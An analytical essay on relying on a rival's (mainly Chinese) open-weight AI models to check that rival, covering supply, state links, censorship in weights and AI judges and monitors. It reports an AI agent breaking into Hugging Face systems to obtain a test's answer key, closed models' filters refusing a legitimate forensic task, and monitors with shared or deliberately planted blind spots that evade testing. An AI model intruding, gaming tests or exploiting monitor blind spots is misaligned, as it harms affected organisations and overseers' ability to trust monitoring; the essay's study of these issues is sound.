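# Relying on a rival's open-weight AI models to check that rival

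## Open-weight models, the argument that they limit power, and who supplies them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the model's output for a given input, and the largest models have a trillion or more of them. The developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights on servers they control and let customers use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API).

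Many people defend open-weight models as a check on concentrated power, meaning something that limits what a powerful actor can do. If capable AI is free to download, the reasoning goes, no single company or state can keep it for itself. But the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese laboratories. A country that fears Chinese dominance in AI, and wants open models as insurance against it, may find that China supplies the insurance. Whether that can work depends on what a supplier hands over when it releases a model. (The supplier is the laboratory that trains and releases the model, together with the state that has authority over it where that matters.)

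### What a release contains and what it leaves out

A typical release consists of the weights, a description of the model's architecture, the code needed to run it and a technical report. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) compared four leading Chinese model families in *Beyond DeepSeek* and found that each provided all of these. Suppliers usually hold back the training data, the training code and the intermediate versions of the model saved during training.

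This is why many researchers do not call such models open source. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves that term for releases that include training data and code, such as Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the institute Ai2. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the standard definition of open source, and none included the required account of its data. Someone who has only the weights can see how the model responds to any input they think to try, but cannot look up what the developer taught it, or when. Weights are like compiled software without its source code, except that they are harder to read than machine code, and even the full training data would not explain every answer.

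A model acquires its behaviour in stages. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting base model has most of the final model's knowledge but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. In post-training, the developer trains the base model on example answers and rewards it for outputs that people or automated tests score well. This stage largely shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. Some suppliers publish both the base model and the post-trained model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.

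Other developers can build on a released model through fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning means training the model further, usually on far less data than the supplier used. Singapore's national AI programme, for instance, chose Qwen3 as the basis for its flagship language model. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, which passes on behaviour without copying weights. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The Llama version therefore combines American pre-training with reasoning behaviour learned from a Chinese model.

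Distillation works on closed models too, with or without the owner's consent. In a November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers harvesting outputs from American models through fraudulent accounts.

A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning, merging or distilling another model. Derivatives matter for trust because they can carry a supplier's choices into products that do not bear the supplier's name. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, a tag records a derivative's parent, but a company that puts a renamed model inside its own product may not disclose the model's origin.

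### The argument that open weights limit power

The case for open weights as a check has three steps.

1. No one can recall a released copy. The provider of a closed model can raise the price, alter the model overnight, or cut off a customer or a whole country. Once the weights are on someone else's disk, the provider has no such switch.
2. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the copy, without the supplier's permission or knowledge.
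3. So no one controls all access to AI of that quality. The leading company can still charge for being better, but it cannot dictate terms as though its customers had no alternative.

The hardware condition in the second step limits who can run the largest models. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone fill about a terabyte of memory, so running the model takes a server full of high-end chips. Smaller models run on a laptop or a phone, though, and people who cannot afford a server can rent one. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips, without using DeepSeek's own service.

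There is some reason to think open models limit power as the argument predicts. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that good enough Chinese open models may reduce the world's reliance on American companies that sell access through APIs. But even in the most favorable case, an open model that trails the best closed one limits the leader's advantage without removing it. Developers also can't withdraw dangerous abilities once they release the weights. The House chairmen note that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese firm Zhipu that has very strong cyber capabilities, and Zhipu cannot take the model back.

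None of the three steps depends on who released the weights, so access survives even when the supplier is the actor one hopes to limit. Moonshot cannot recall a downloaded copy of Kimi, just as Meta cannot recall Llama, and an American hospital that runs Kimi on an isolated server sends Moonshot no data. But the argument covers only access, and it depends on two assumptions, that the contents of the copies are acceptable and that new releases will keep coming. The supplier chose the training data and post-training for every copy, so any slant or hidden behaviour spreads with the copies. The supplier also decides whether there will be a next release. Both problems would matter little if there were many independent suppliers, because users could compare models and switch. How much they matter in practice therefore depends on how concentrated the supply is.

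### The supply in December 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. Raschka took an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

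So the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one about six. A country that refused all Chinese open models would have given up about three months of progress, which would hardly be prohibitive for most uses. These figures describe a single moment, when Ergo's weights had been public for two days.

Estimates of the gap vary with the tests used. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was only about two months behind. CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included some that were not public. On a public software-engineering test, DeepSeek's model solved 74% of the tasks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished test of moving programs from one language to another, the scores were 44% and 78%. For cybersecurity,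 Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, about half a year behind closed models. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Three months is therefore best read as the gap, on broad tests, between open-weight models and the best models the public can buy. The gap to the leading laboratories' internal models is probably larger.

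The supply is much more lopsided when measured by which models people build on. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Qwen's February share may have been unusually high because Alibaba released a new generation that month, but its share had been at least 40% since May 2025. By August 2026, developers had made more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026).

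The shift is visible in South Korea, an American ally. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a count by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them and American models for 35.9%, compared with 1.2% and 79.5% in 2023. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story, but the count came from a Korean think tank and agrees with the global trend.

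These numbers measure dependence only roughly. Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers counts once. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and Qwen's lead comes largely from that class. These small models cost far less to train than a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a determined country could replace them sooner. Users also don't seem to avoid American open models when good ones exist. Adoption of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super was roughly 17 to 20 times the target that Lambert and Brand set for models of their size.

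### What "state-linked" means

American officials often describe Chinese AI laboratories as linked to the state. The phrase covers state shareholdings, financial support and legal obligations. Firms differ a good deal in how much of their shares the state holds and how much financial support it gives them.

*Built and Owned* (2026), by the commercial ownership-data firm WireScreen, traces each shareholder in five Chinese AI start-ups to its ultimate owners as of August 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 81.6% of its Chinese operating company, and a national AI fund held 0.28%. The fund's stake was reportedly the only outside stake with voting rights. These figures may be out of date, because The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes a later round that brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

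WireScreen found that eighteen government bodies together held 18.1% of Moonshot through funds and partnerships on its share register, although the register itself listed no government body. The largest of these government holders was the national social security fund, at 7.4%. Cheng (2026) had reported in the state-run China Daily in May that the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile and state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai were joining as investors. At Zhipu, government bodies held 4.9% and Tsinghua University another 3.5%. WireScreen cautions that ownership is not the same as control. Moonshot's founder kept 51.8%, and a pension fund that holds its stake through several layers of other investors has no obvious say over training data.

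Accounts of state support differ too. Meinhardt and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that the government had mostly helped by creating favourable conditions, such as trained engineers and computing infrastructure, and that DeepSeek had succeeded with little or no direct support. The House chairmen, writing eleven months later, say that leading developers sustain heavy losses with the help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The difference is partly one of emphasis and partly one of timing. WireScreen found that none of the five start-ups began as a state-owned company and that state capital came later.

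Some suppliers are on US government lists. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send it American technology. In June 2026 the Defense Department added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. These listings are judgements about the companies, not findings about what is in their models' weights, and the Entity List does not stop Americans from downloading Zhipu's models.

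Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. The duty applies to wholly private start-ups as well as state-owned firms, so the difference between a 0.28% and an 18.1% shareholding matters less than it first appears. The law does not mention AI, and it is unclear whether an agency could use it to make a laboratory alter a model. A laboratory that received such a request would probably find it hard to refuse, and could not lawfully talk about it.

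The existence of this legal power is not evidence that anyone has used it on a model. Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor (behaviour that someone plants to appear only on a particular input) in an advanced AI system, though the secrecy duty makes the lack of known cases less reassuring. The House chairmen argue from a model's origin. They say that a model brings its developers' priorities with it, and that those developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Published content rules for models on the Chinese market show that the state shapes what models say, but they are not evidence of secret tampering. A cautious buyer can plan around the legal power without claiming that anyone has used it.

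The position looks much the same to a country that depends on American models. Its supplier answers to a foreign government, and if the model is closed, the country has no copy to keep if relations worsen. State shareholding may not remain unique to China either. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) describes reported talks between the Trump administration and several laboratories, including OpenAI, about the government taking an equity stake.

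## Which checks survive when the supplier is the one being checked

An open-weight model supplied by a rival is well suited to some ways of checking that rival's power and badly suited to others. Someone worried about a rival in AI may want to keep a substitute in case the rival cuts off access, defend networks against its hackers, expose its propaganda and abuses, judge or monitor its AI systems, or keep some bargaining power in dealing with it.

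Whether a check survives depends on four properties of the model doing the checking. *Capability* means the model is good enough at the task. *Local control* means it runs on the user's own machines, so the supplier cannot switch it off or see its inputs. *Neutrality* means it treats the supplier, and the state behind it, as it would treat anyone else. *Independent errors* means it does not tend to miss the same things as the system it is checking.

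| Job | What the model must supply | Can the rival's own open model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a substitute | Adequate capability, local control | Yes, for copies already downloaded |
| Defending networks | Capability near the attacker's, local control, neutrality about the attacker | Yes against third parties, less surely against the supplier |
| Exposing propaganda and abuses | Neutrality about the rival | No, except for narrow tasks that someone can verify |
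| Judging or monitoring AI systems | Independent errors, neutrality, capability | Only alongside a model of different origin |
| Keeping bargaining power | An alternative that the other side does not control | Yes against other suppliers, only partly against its own |

### Keeping a substitute

The rival cannot withdraw a downloaded copy of its model, so the copy makes a good substitute if it does the work well enough, even if it isn't neutral. A hospital that uses Kimi to summarise patient notes is not harmed if Kimi is evasive about Chinese politics. It also doesn't matter much whether Kimi makes the same mistakes as other Chinese models, because the hospital is not using it to check them.

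People who disagree about open weights mostly agree that they give users this kind of independence. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by Microsoft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the campaign to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American models. The signatories argued that open weights let customers keep control of their data, adapt models to their own needs and avoid lock-in to one provider.

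Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. He replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban. He agreed that open weights give customers more control and, at least for some uses, increase competition. Both sides have money at stake, but Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so their agreement carries some weight.

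The signatories did not mention China. Their argument about control holds for any supplier, but their argument about security depends more on who the supplier is.

### Defending networks

A security team needs a model that can follow what an attacker did and will process real attack code. The team also needs to keep stolen passwords and system details away from outsiders. An incident in July 2026 tested all three requirements.

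Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's production systems. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a server that processed it, collected credentials there, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face's team first used leading closed models through their APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

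The team then used its own servers to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, the Beijing company on the US Entity List. With it, the team took hours rather than days to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. Neither the attack data nor the credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it when it published its account on 16 July. OpenAI then acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's models were trying to get the answer key to a test called ExploitGym. A Chinese model helped investigate this break-in by an American laboratory's models.

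I think a supplier's models can probably check third parties more easily than they can check the supplier, but this case is evidence only about third parties. Zhipu had no evident reason to train GLM-5.2 to overlook OpenAI's activities, and the model was useful. Nobody gave it a comparable log from a Chinese intrusion, so we can't compare the two. Conflict of interest also doesn't explain why the closed models failed, since Anthropic's filters blocked an investigation into what turned out to be a competitor's models. GLM-5.2 helped because it could be run under local control and would process the logs, so an American open model of similar ability might have done as well. Hugging Face advised having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own hardware before an incident.

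The model's analysis is probably less reliable when the intruder is Chinese, because the supplier or its government would then have an interest in the result. Invented events would be fairly easy to catch, because investigators can look up each reported event in the log. Omissions are harder to catch, because if the supplier had trained the model to pass over certain tools or addresses, someone would have to go through thousands of events without its help to notice. A team that suspects the supplier's government can reduce this risk by running a second model of different origin on the same log.

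The supplier also limits how capable a model the defender can get from it, because it chooses which models to release and can keep better ones. If it does, anyone who relies only on its released models faces an attacker with a stronger one. Even if it keeps nothing back, the defender's downloaded model can at best match the supplier's. This limit doesn't apply against a third party, whose models may be weaker than the ones the defender downloaded. Amodei raised an extreme case of withholding, writing that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its Ministry of State Security. He gave no evidence that such a model exists. A supplier can be ahead of its own releases without a secret military programme, since developers usually test a model for some time before they publish it.

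The ceiling matters less to a defender who has other models to use. An American bank can use closed models stronger than any Chinese release, provided their filters don't block the work. A government that cannot buy those models, or does not trust them with its data, can use only the models that others choose to publish.

The open letter and Amodei's reply disagree about whether wide access helps defenders. Microsoft and the other signatories wrote that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many teams with open models will find and fix more weaknesses. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories on cybersecurity, since the open model GLM-5.2 worked after the closed ones had refused, but it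 isn't evidence about biology. Even in cybersecurity, it doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 too.

### Exposing propaganda and abuses

A journalist or intelligence analyst who documents abuses needs a model whose output reflects the evidence, and a rival's model is weakest at this. When Reporters Without Borders tested three Chinese chatbots for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, an answer from Alibaba's Qwen described reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation". A more capable model would not fix this, since more fluent writing can make the official account more convincing. Switching suppliers does not guarantee neutrality either. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude and GPT models can also reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media.

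A Chinese model may well be good at transcribing an interview or translating a procurement notice, and a bilingual reader can check a sample against the original. Asking it which of a thousand documents matter is riskier, because nobody will look at the ones it leaves out.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, to help measure political bias. They wrote hypothetical legal cases in which one country attacks or harms another, then swapped the two countries and kept every other fact the same. A model that treats countries alike should give the same legal analysis both times. Seven open-weight models, three of them Chinese, analysed 5,600 such pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how unevenly each model treated the two countries, and GLM-4.7 then scored all the pairs again.

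Claude gave the highest bias scores to two of the Chinese models, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.7, and GLM-4.7 ranked the models consistently with Claude. So a Chinese model helped confirm bias in other Chinese models. But the task suited GLM-4.7, which had to compare two texts against a fixed scoring guide and didn't have to say what China had done. The researchers could also compare its scores with those of Claude and two human annotators, and none of the models it judged came from its own developer, Zhipu.

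### Judging and monitoring the rival's AI systems

Developers now routinely use one language model to grade another's answers or to monitor what an AI agent does. Such a checker is useful only if it detects the other model's errors, so its own errors need to be at least partly independent of that model's.

Suppose a monitor normally misses 10 of every 100 bad acts by an AI agent. Now suppose it shares a blind spot with the agent, perhaps because both learned from the same flawed examples of secure code, and 30 of the 100 acts fall into that blind spot. The monitor misses all 30 and a tenth of the other 70, for a total of 37, nearly four times as many as expected.

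If a share *s* of the bad acts falls in the monitor's blind spot and the monitor misses a share *m* of the rest, it misses *s* + (1 − *s*)*m* in total. With *s* at 30% and *m* at 10%, that is 37%. Halving *m* would reduce the total to 33.5%, while halving the blind spot would reduce it to 23.5%. A buyer who tested the monitor on another agent's bad acts would measure the 10% miss rate and not detect the blind spot.

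*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Nine models judged whether 39 models had answered exam questions correctly, without seeing the right answers. The study measured similarity by how often two models agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. (Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance.) The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of this correlation reflected accuracy, since better models also tend to resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

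In one of their examples, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model, 41% to 51%.

Newer work finds that judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family, though not everywhere. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgements from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models that compared pairs of answers. To avoid mistaking quality for favouritism, they compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with the other three judges' support for those same answers. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Qwen's answers got 62% support from the Qwen judge and 54% from the others. Familiarity seems to explain much of the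 effect, because judges tended to prefer text that was more predictable to them.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, reports no detectable family preference among Qwen3, Llama and Sarvam judges when human ratings were the baseline. The bias is probably real but varies with the models and the task, so it is worth measuring for the judge one plans to use.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges also favour models trained on the judge's own outputs, so a judge may be biased towards a model with a different family name. A country worried about China may also choose a checker with a local brand that is in fact a Qwen derivative. Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, so two picked at random would both descend from Qwen almost half the time. And if Chinese developers distilled American models, as the House chairmen allege, an American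 judge may rate the resulting models too highly.

Using a checker from another developer helps less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Sharing a developer raised the figure by only about two percentage points on that leaderboard and about seven on a second. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models.

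*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much independence a panel of AI judges loses when their errors are correlated. Nine judges from seven model families, including Qwen and DeepSeek, decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with those of 100 people. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, were the most closely correlated pair, and Mistral and DeepSeek were nearly as correlated.

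Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families can lower the correlation and still achieve little. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false claims. The first term is then 4%, and it stays there however different the checkers are. The second term is 16% times the correlation. In their experiments with 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In this example, that would lower the share that slips past both from 9.8% to 8.2%. Making both checkers twice as accurate, at the original correlation, would lower it to 4.2%. (The monitor example above held the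 blind spot fixed, but a more accurate checker will often have a smaller one.)

The measured gain from pairing models from different families was smaller still. When the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activations, both models missed a false claim 9.8% of the time if they came from the same family and 8.9% if they came from different ones. With another way of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by knowing the models' families. On average, the second model caught only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. That makes a 30% blind spot look quite plausible, although judging fixed factual claims is easier to study than monitoring an agent at work.

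A second developer's model can still be worth adding. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude had produced. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come more from the outside model's skill as a reviewer than from its being a different model. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude.

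For someone monitoring Chinese AI systems, a Chinese checker is modestly worse at catching accidental errors than a comparable one from elsewhere, but a capable Chinese checker may still beat a weak foreign one. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks correct answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself. A released model could likewise underrate a stronger one that the supplier kept back.

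These studies all concern unintended errors. A supplier could also plant a blind spot deliberately, and it might not show up in any measured correlation, because the checker would behave normally on every test that lacked the trigger. This is the main reason not to use a rival's model as the only monitor of that rival's systems, however well it scores.

### Keeping bargaining power

Bargaining power depends on how well each side would manage if talks failed. A European company that can run the Chinese model Kimi on its own servers can switch to it if an American provider raises its prices. Having that copy gives the company less leverage over China, which can still threaten to withhold the next release.

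The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees the dependence as a serious danger. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that wide adoption of Chinese AI gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage over foreign users, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The paper says Chinese systems spread through open weights, compressed models and very low API prices.

A supplier has fewer sources of leverage over a company that runs downloaded weights than over an API customer. Its leverage has to come from what the company will want later, or from the cost of rebuilding products around another model. For the largest models, that leverage looks limited while the best American open model is only about three months behind the best Chinese one. It could easily grow if American companies stopped releasing strong open models.

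CNAS and Amodei also focus on different dangers. Amodei mainly fears that China will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether American businesses use Chinese open models, so he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop large-scale distillation of American models. CNAS worries about adoption as well, because a country can come to depend on Chinese systems even if they aren't the most powerful. Both could be right, because limiting China's capabilities is a separate problem from limiting others' dependence on it.

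CNAS's six recommendations include publishing a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and sharing information with allies every month, but not a ban. Those steps would help buyers choose, but they would not give anyone a new alternative. A country that wants leverage over its supplier needs a model from someone else. That model can be slightly worse than the Chinese one, as long as the country could tolerate switching to it.

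## How censorship and political slant get into the weights

A Chinese model may avoid or distort a political topic because its developer kept certain documents out of the training data, trained it to answer in an approved way, or runs a filter on its own website and API. Downloaded weights include the effects of training but not the filter, so the results of testing DeepSeek's website may not apply to a copy of DeepSeek on a hospital's server.

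### From the content rules to the model

China's main rules on what AI services may generate are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises them. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the service to the public. Article 21 makes violations punishable under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

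Testing rules turn these broad phrases into things a company can check. According to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, the rules require a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and 611 services had registered by November 2025. Enforcement affects training data as well as filters. After a campaign between April and July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages, and that other companies had improved the software that blocks politically sensitive content.

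These duties apply to services, not to model weights. But a laboratory often releases the same model that it offers to the Chinese public, and making a separate uncensored version for foreigners would cost money and risk trouble. Chinese rules for chatbots can therefore affect the models that companies download in other countries, such as Brazil.

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, says developers have to leave politically sensitive material out of training and build filters to catch prohibited output. A model can't repeat an account of an event that was missing from its training data, and such gaps also affect how it connects ideas. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) cites research on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts they appear in. The research found that embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia,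 had weaker associations with democracy and freedom.

Training data can slant a model without any decision by the developer. Fortune describes a study in *Nature* that found evidence of Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data. Two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, although OpenAI and Anthropic had no duty to uphold core socialist values.

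Post-training is more precise and takes very little material. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning, then repeated the training with a few censored answers about Taiwan from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 mixed in. With 30 of these answers, about 3% of the training examples, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 Taiwan questions that it had not seen in training. The censorship also spread to Chinese political topics that the added answers did not cover. The model's scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

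### What a downloaded copy keeps

R1 shows that censorship can be in a model's weights. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock reply, even when run privately. It openly declined to answer in only 2.7% of cases. The other 97.3% of replies were stock statements favourable to China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been an inalienable part of China. When the researchers started R1's reasoning with an ordinary opening phrase, it gave full answers to about 98% of the prompts, so the weights still contained much of the information R1 had withheld.

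DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 censored only 13% of the same prompts. The researchers had chosen those prompts because R1 censored them, so R1's rate was 100% by design and the comparison exaggerates the gap. But R1's rate was nearly as high on new questions. On 66 of 96 sensitive topics, it censored all 30 questions. R1 and V3 started from the same pre-trained model, so most of the difference between them probably comes from later training.

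The six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 gave censored answers to less than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. DeepSeek had trained them on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, and few of those can have been censored. So whether a derivative inherits its parent's censorship or political slant depends on the distillation examples, and the Taiwan experiment suggests that a few dozen bad ones could be enough to pass them on.

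Tests run through a developer's own service measure the combined effect of the weights and anything the developer adds on its servers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's official API to ask R1, in Chinese, for comments on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored in the news. The API returned an error message for four topics and a blank response for eight, together 1.9% of the total. On another 72 topics (11.1%), R1's reasoning contained key terms from the question but its final answer contained none of them. None of this happened on 20 unrelated control topics.

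Counting words is a crude way to detect suppression because an answer that uses a synonym looks like an omission. This experiment also can't show whether the weights or DeepSeek's servers caused the omissions. The likelier reason R1dacted found much more censorship is that all its prompts were ones R1 was known to censor. Qiu and colleagues suggest the reason is that R1dacted tested distilled models with stricter moderation, but the distilled models barely censored anything.

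Sending the same question to the same model by two routes better separates the effects of the weights from those of the provider's filters. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports. Eight models from Chinese providers made 23,736 attempts, of which 18 ended in refusals. No other model refused. In one case, the Ralph Lauren annual report's mention of business disruption from protests in Hong Kong triggered the filters on Zhipu's and Moonshot's own services. Refusals depended on the access route as well as the model, and going through an intermediary could hide the provider's filter. A bank that ran the weights itself wouldn't encounter these filters.

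Kimi K3 seems to combine a filter with a trained tendency to refuse. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how readily models help with political influence campaigns, includes 200 prompts built on claims critical of China. Kimi K3 complied with these 64 percentage points less often than with benign political prompts. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 (27.5%) before returning any answer. Even if Kimi K3 would have complied with every blocked prompt, the visible blocks leave at least 36 points of the drop unexplained. Most of that remainder probably comes from the weights, although a hosted service can also add hidden instructions to a prompt.

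*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared otherwise identical requests set in China, in another country or in a fictional one. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than other political requests, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The experiments couldn't fully separate the effects of the weights from those of the service around them, but the gap appeared among open-weight models too.

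With a closed model, outsiders usually can't tell which layer of the system produced a refusal. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes this point using R1, whose published weights let anyone run the model without DeepSeek's filter and compare the results. Open weights give a wary customer this advantage, but they don't remove the slant.

### What CAISI measured, and when it stopped publishing

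CAISI, the US testing centre, has scored several Chinese models for what it calls "CCP alignment". It asks a model questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line, then calculates the average percentage of the party's talking points that the answers agree with.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. According to CAISI's figures, reported in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading official narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The pattern persisted when the weights ran locally.

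In December, CAISI published scores for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking of about 7% in English and 26% in Chinese. The Chinese score is about twice DeepSeek V3.1's earlier one, but CAISI warns against comparing the two sets directly because it had added questions and talking points in the meantime. Within the December set, Kimi scored about the same in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. Kimi scored very low in Spanish and Arabic.

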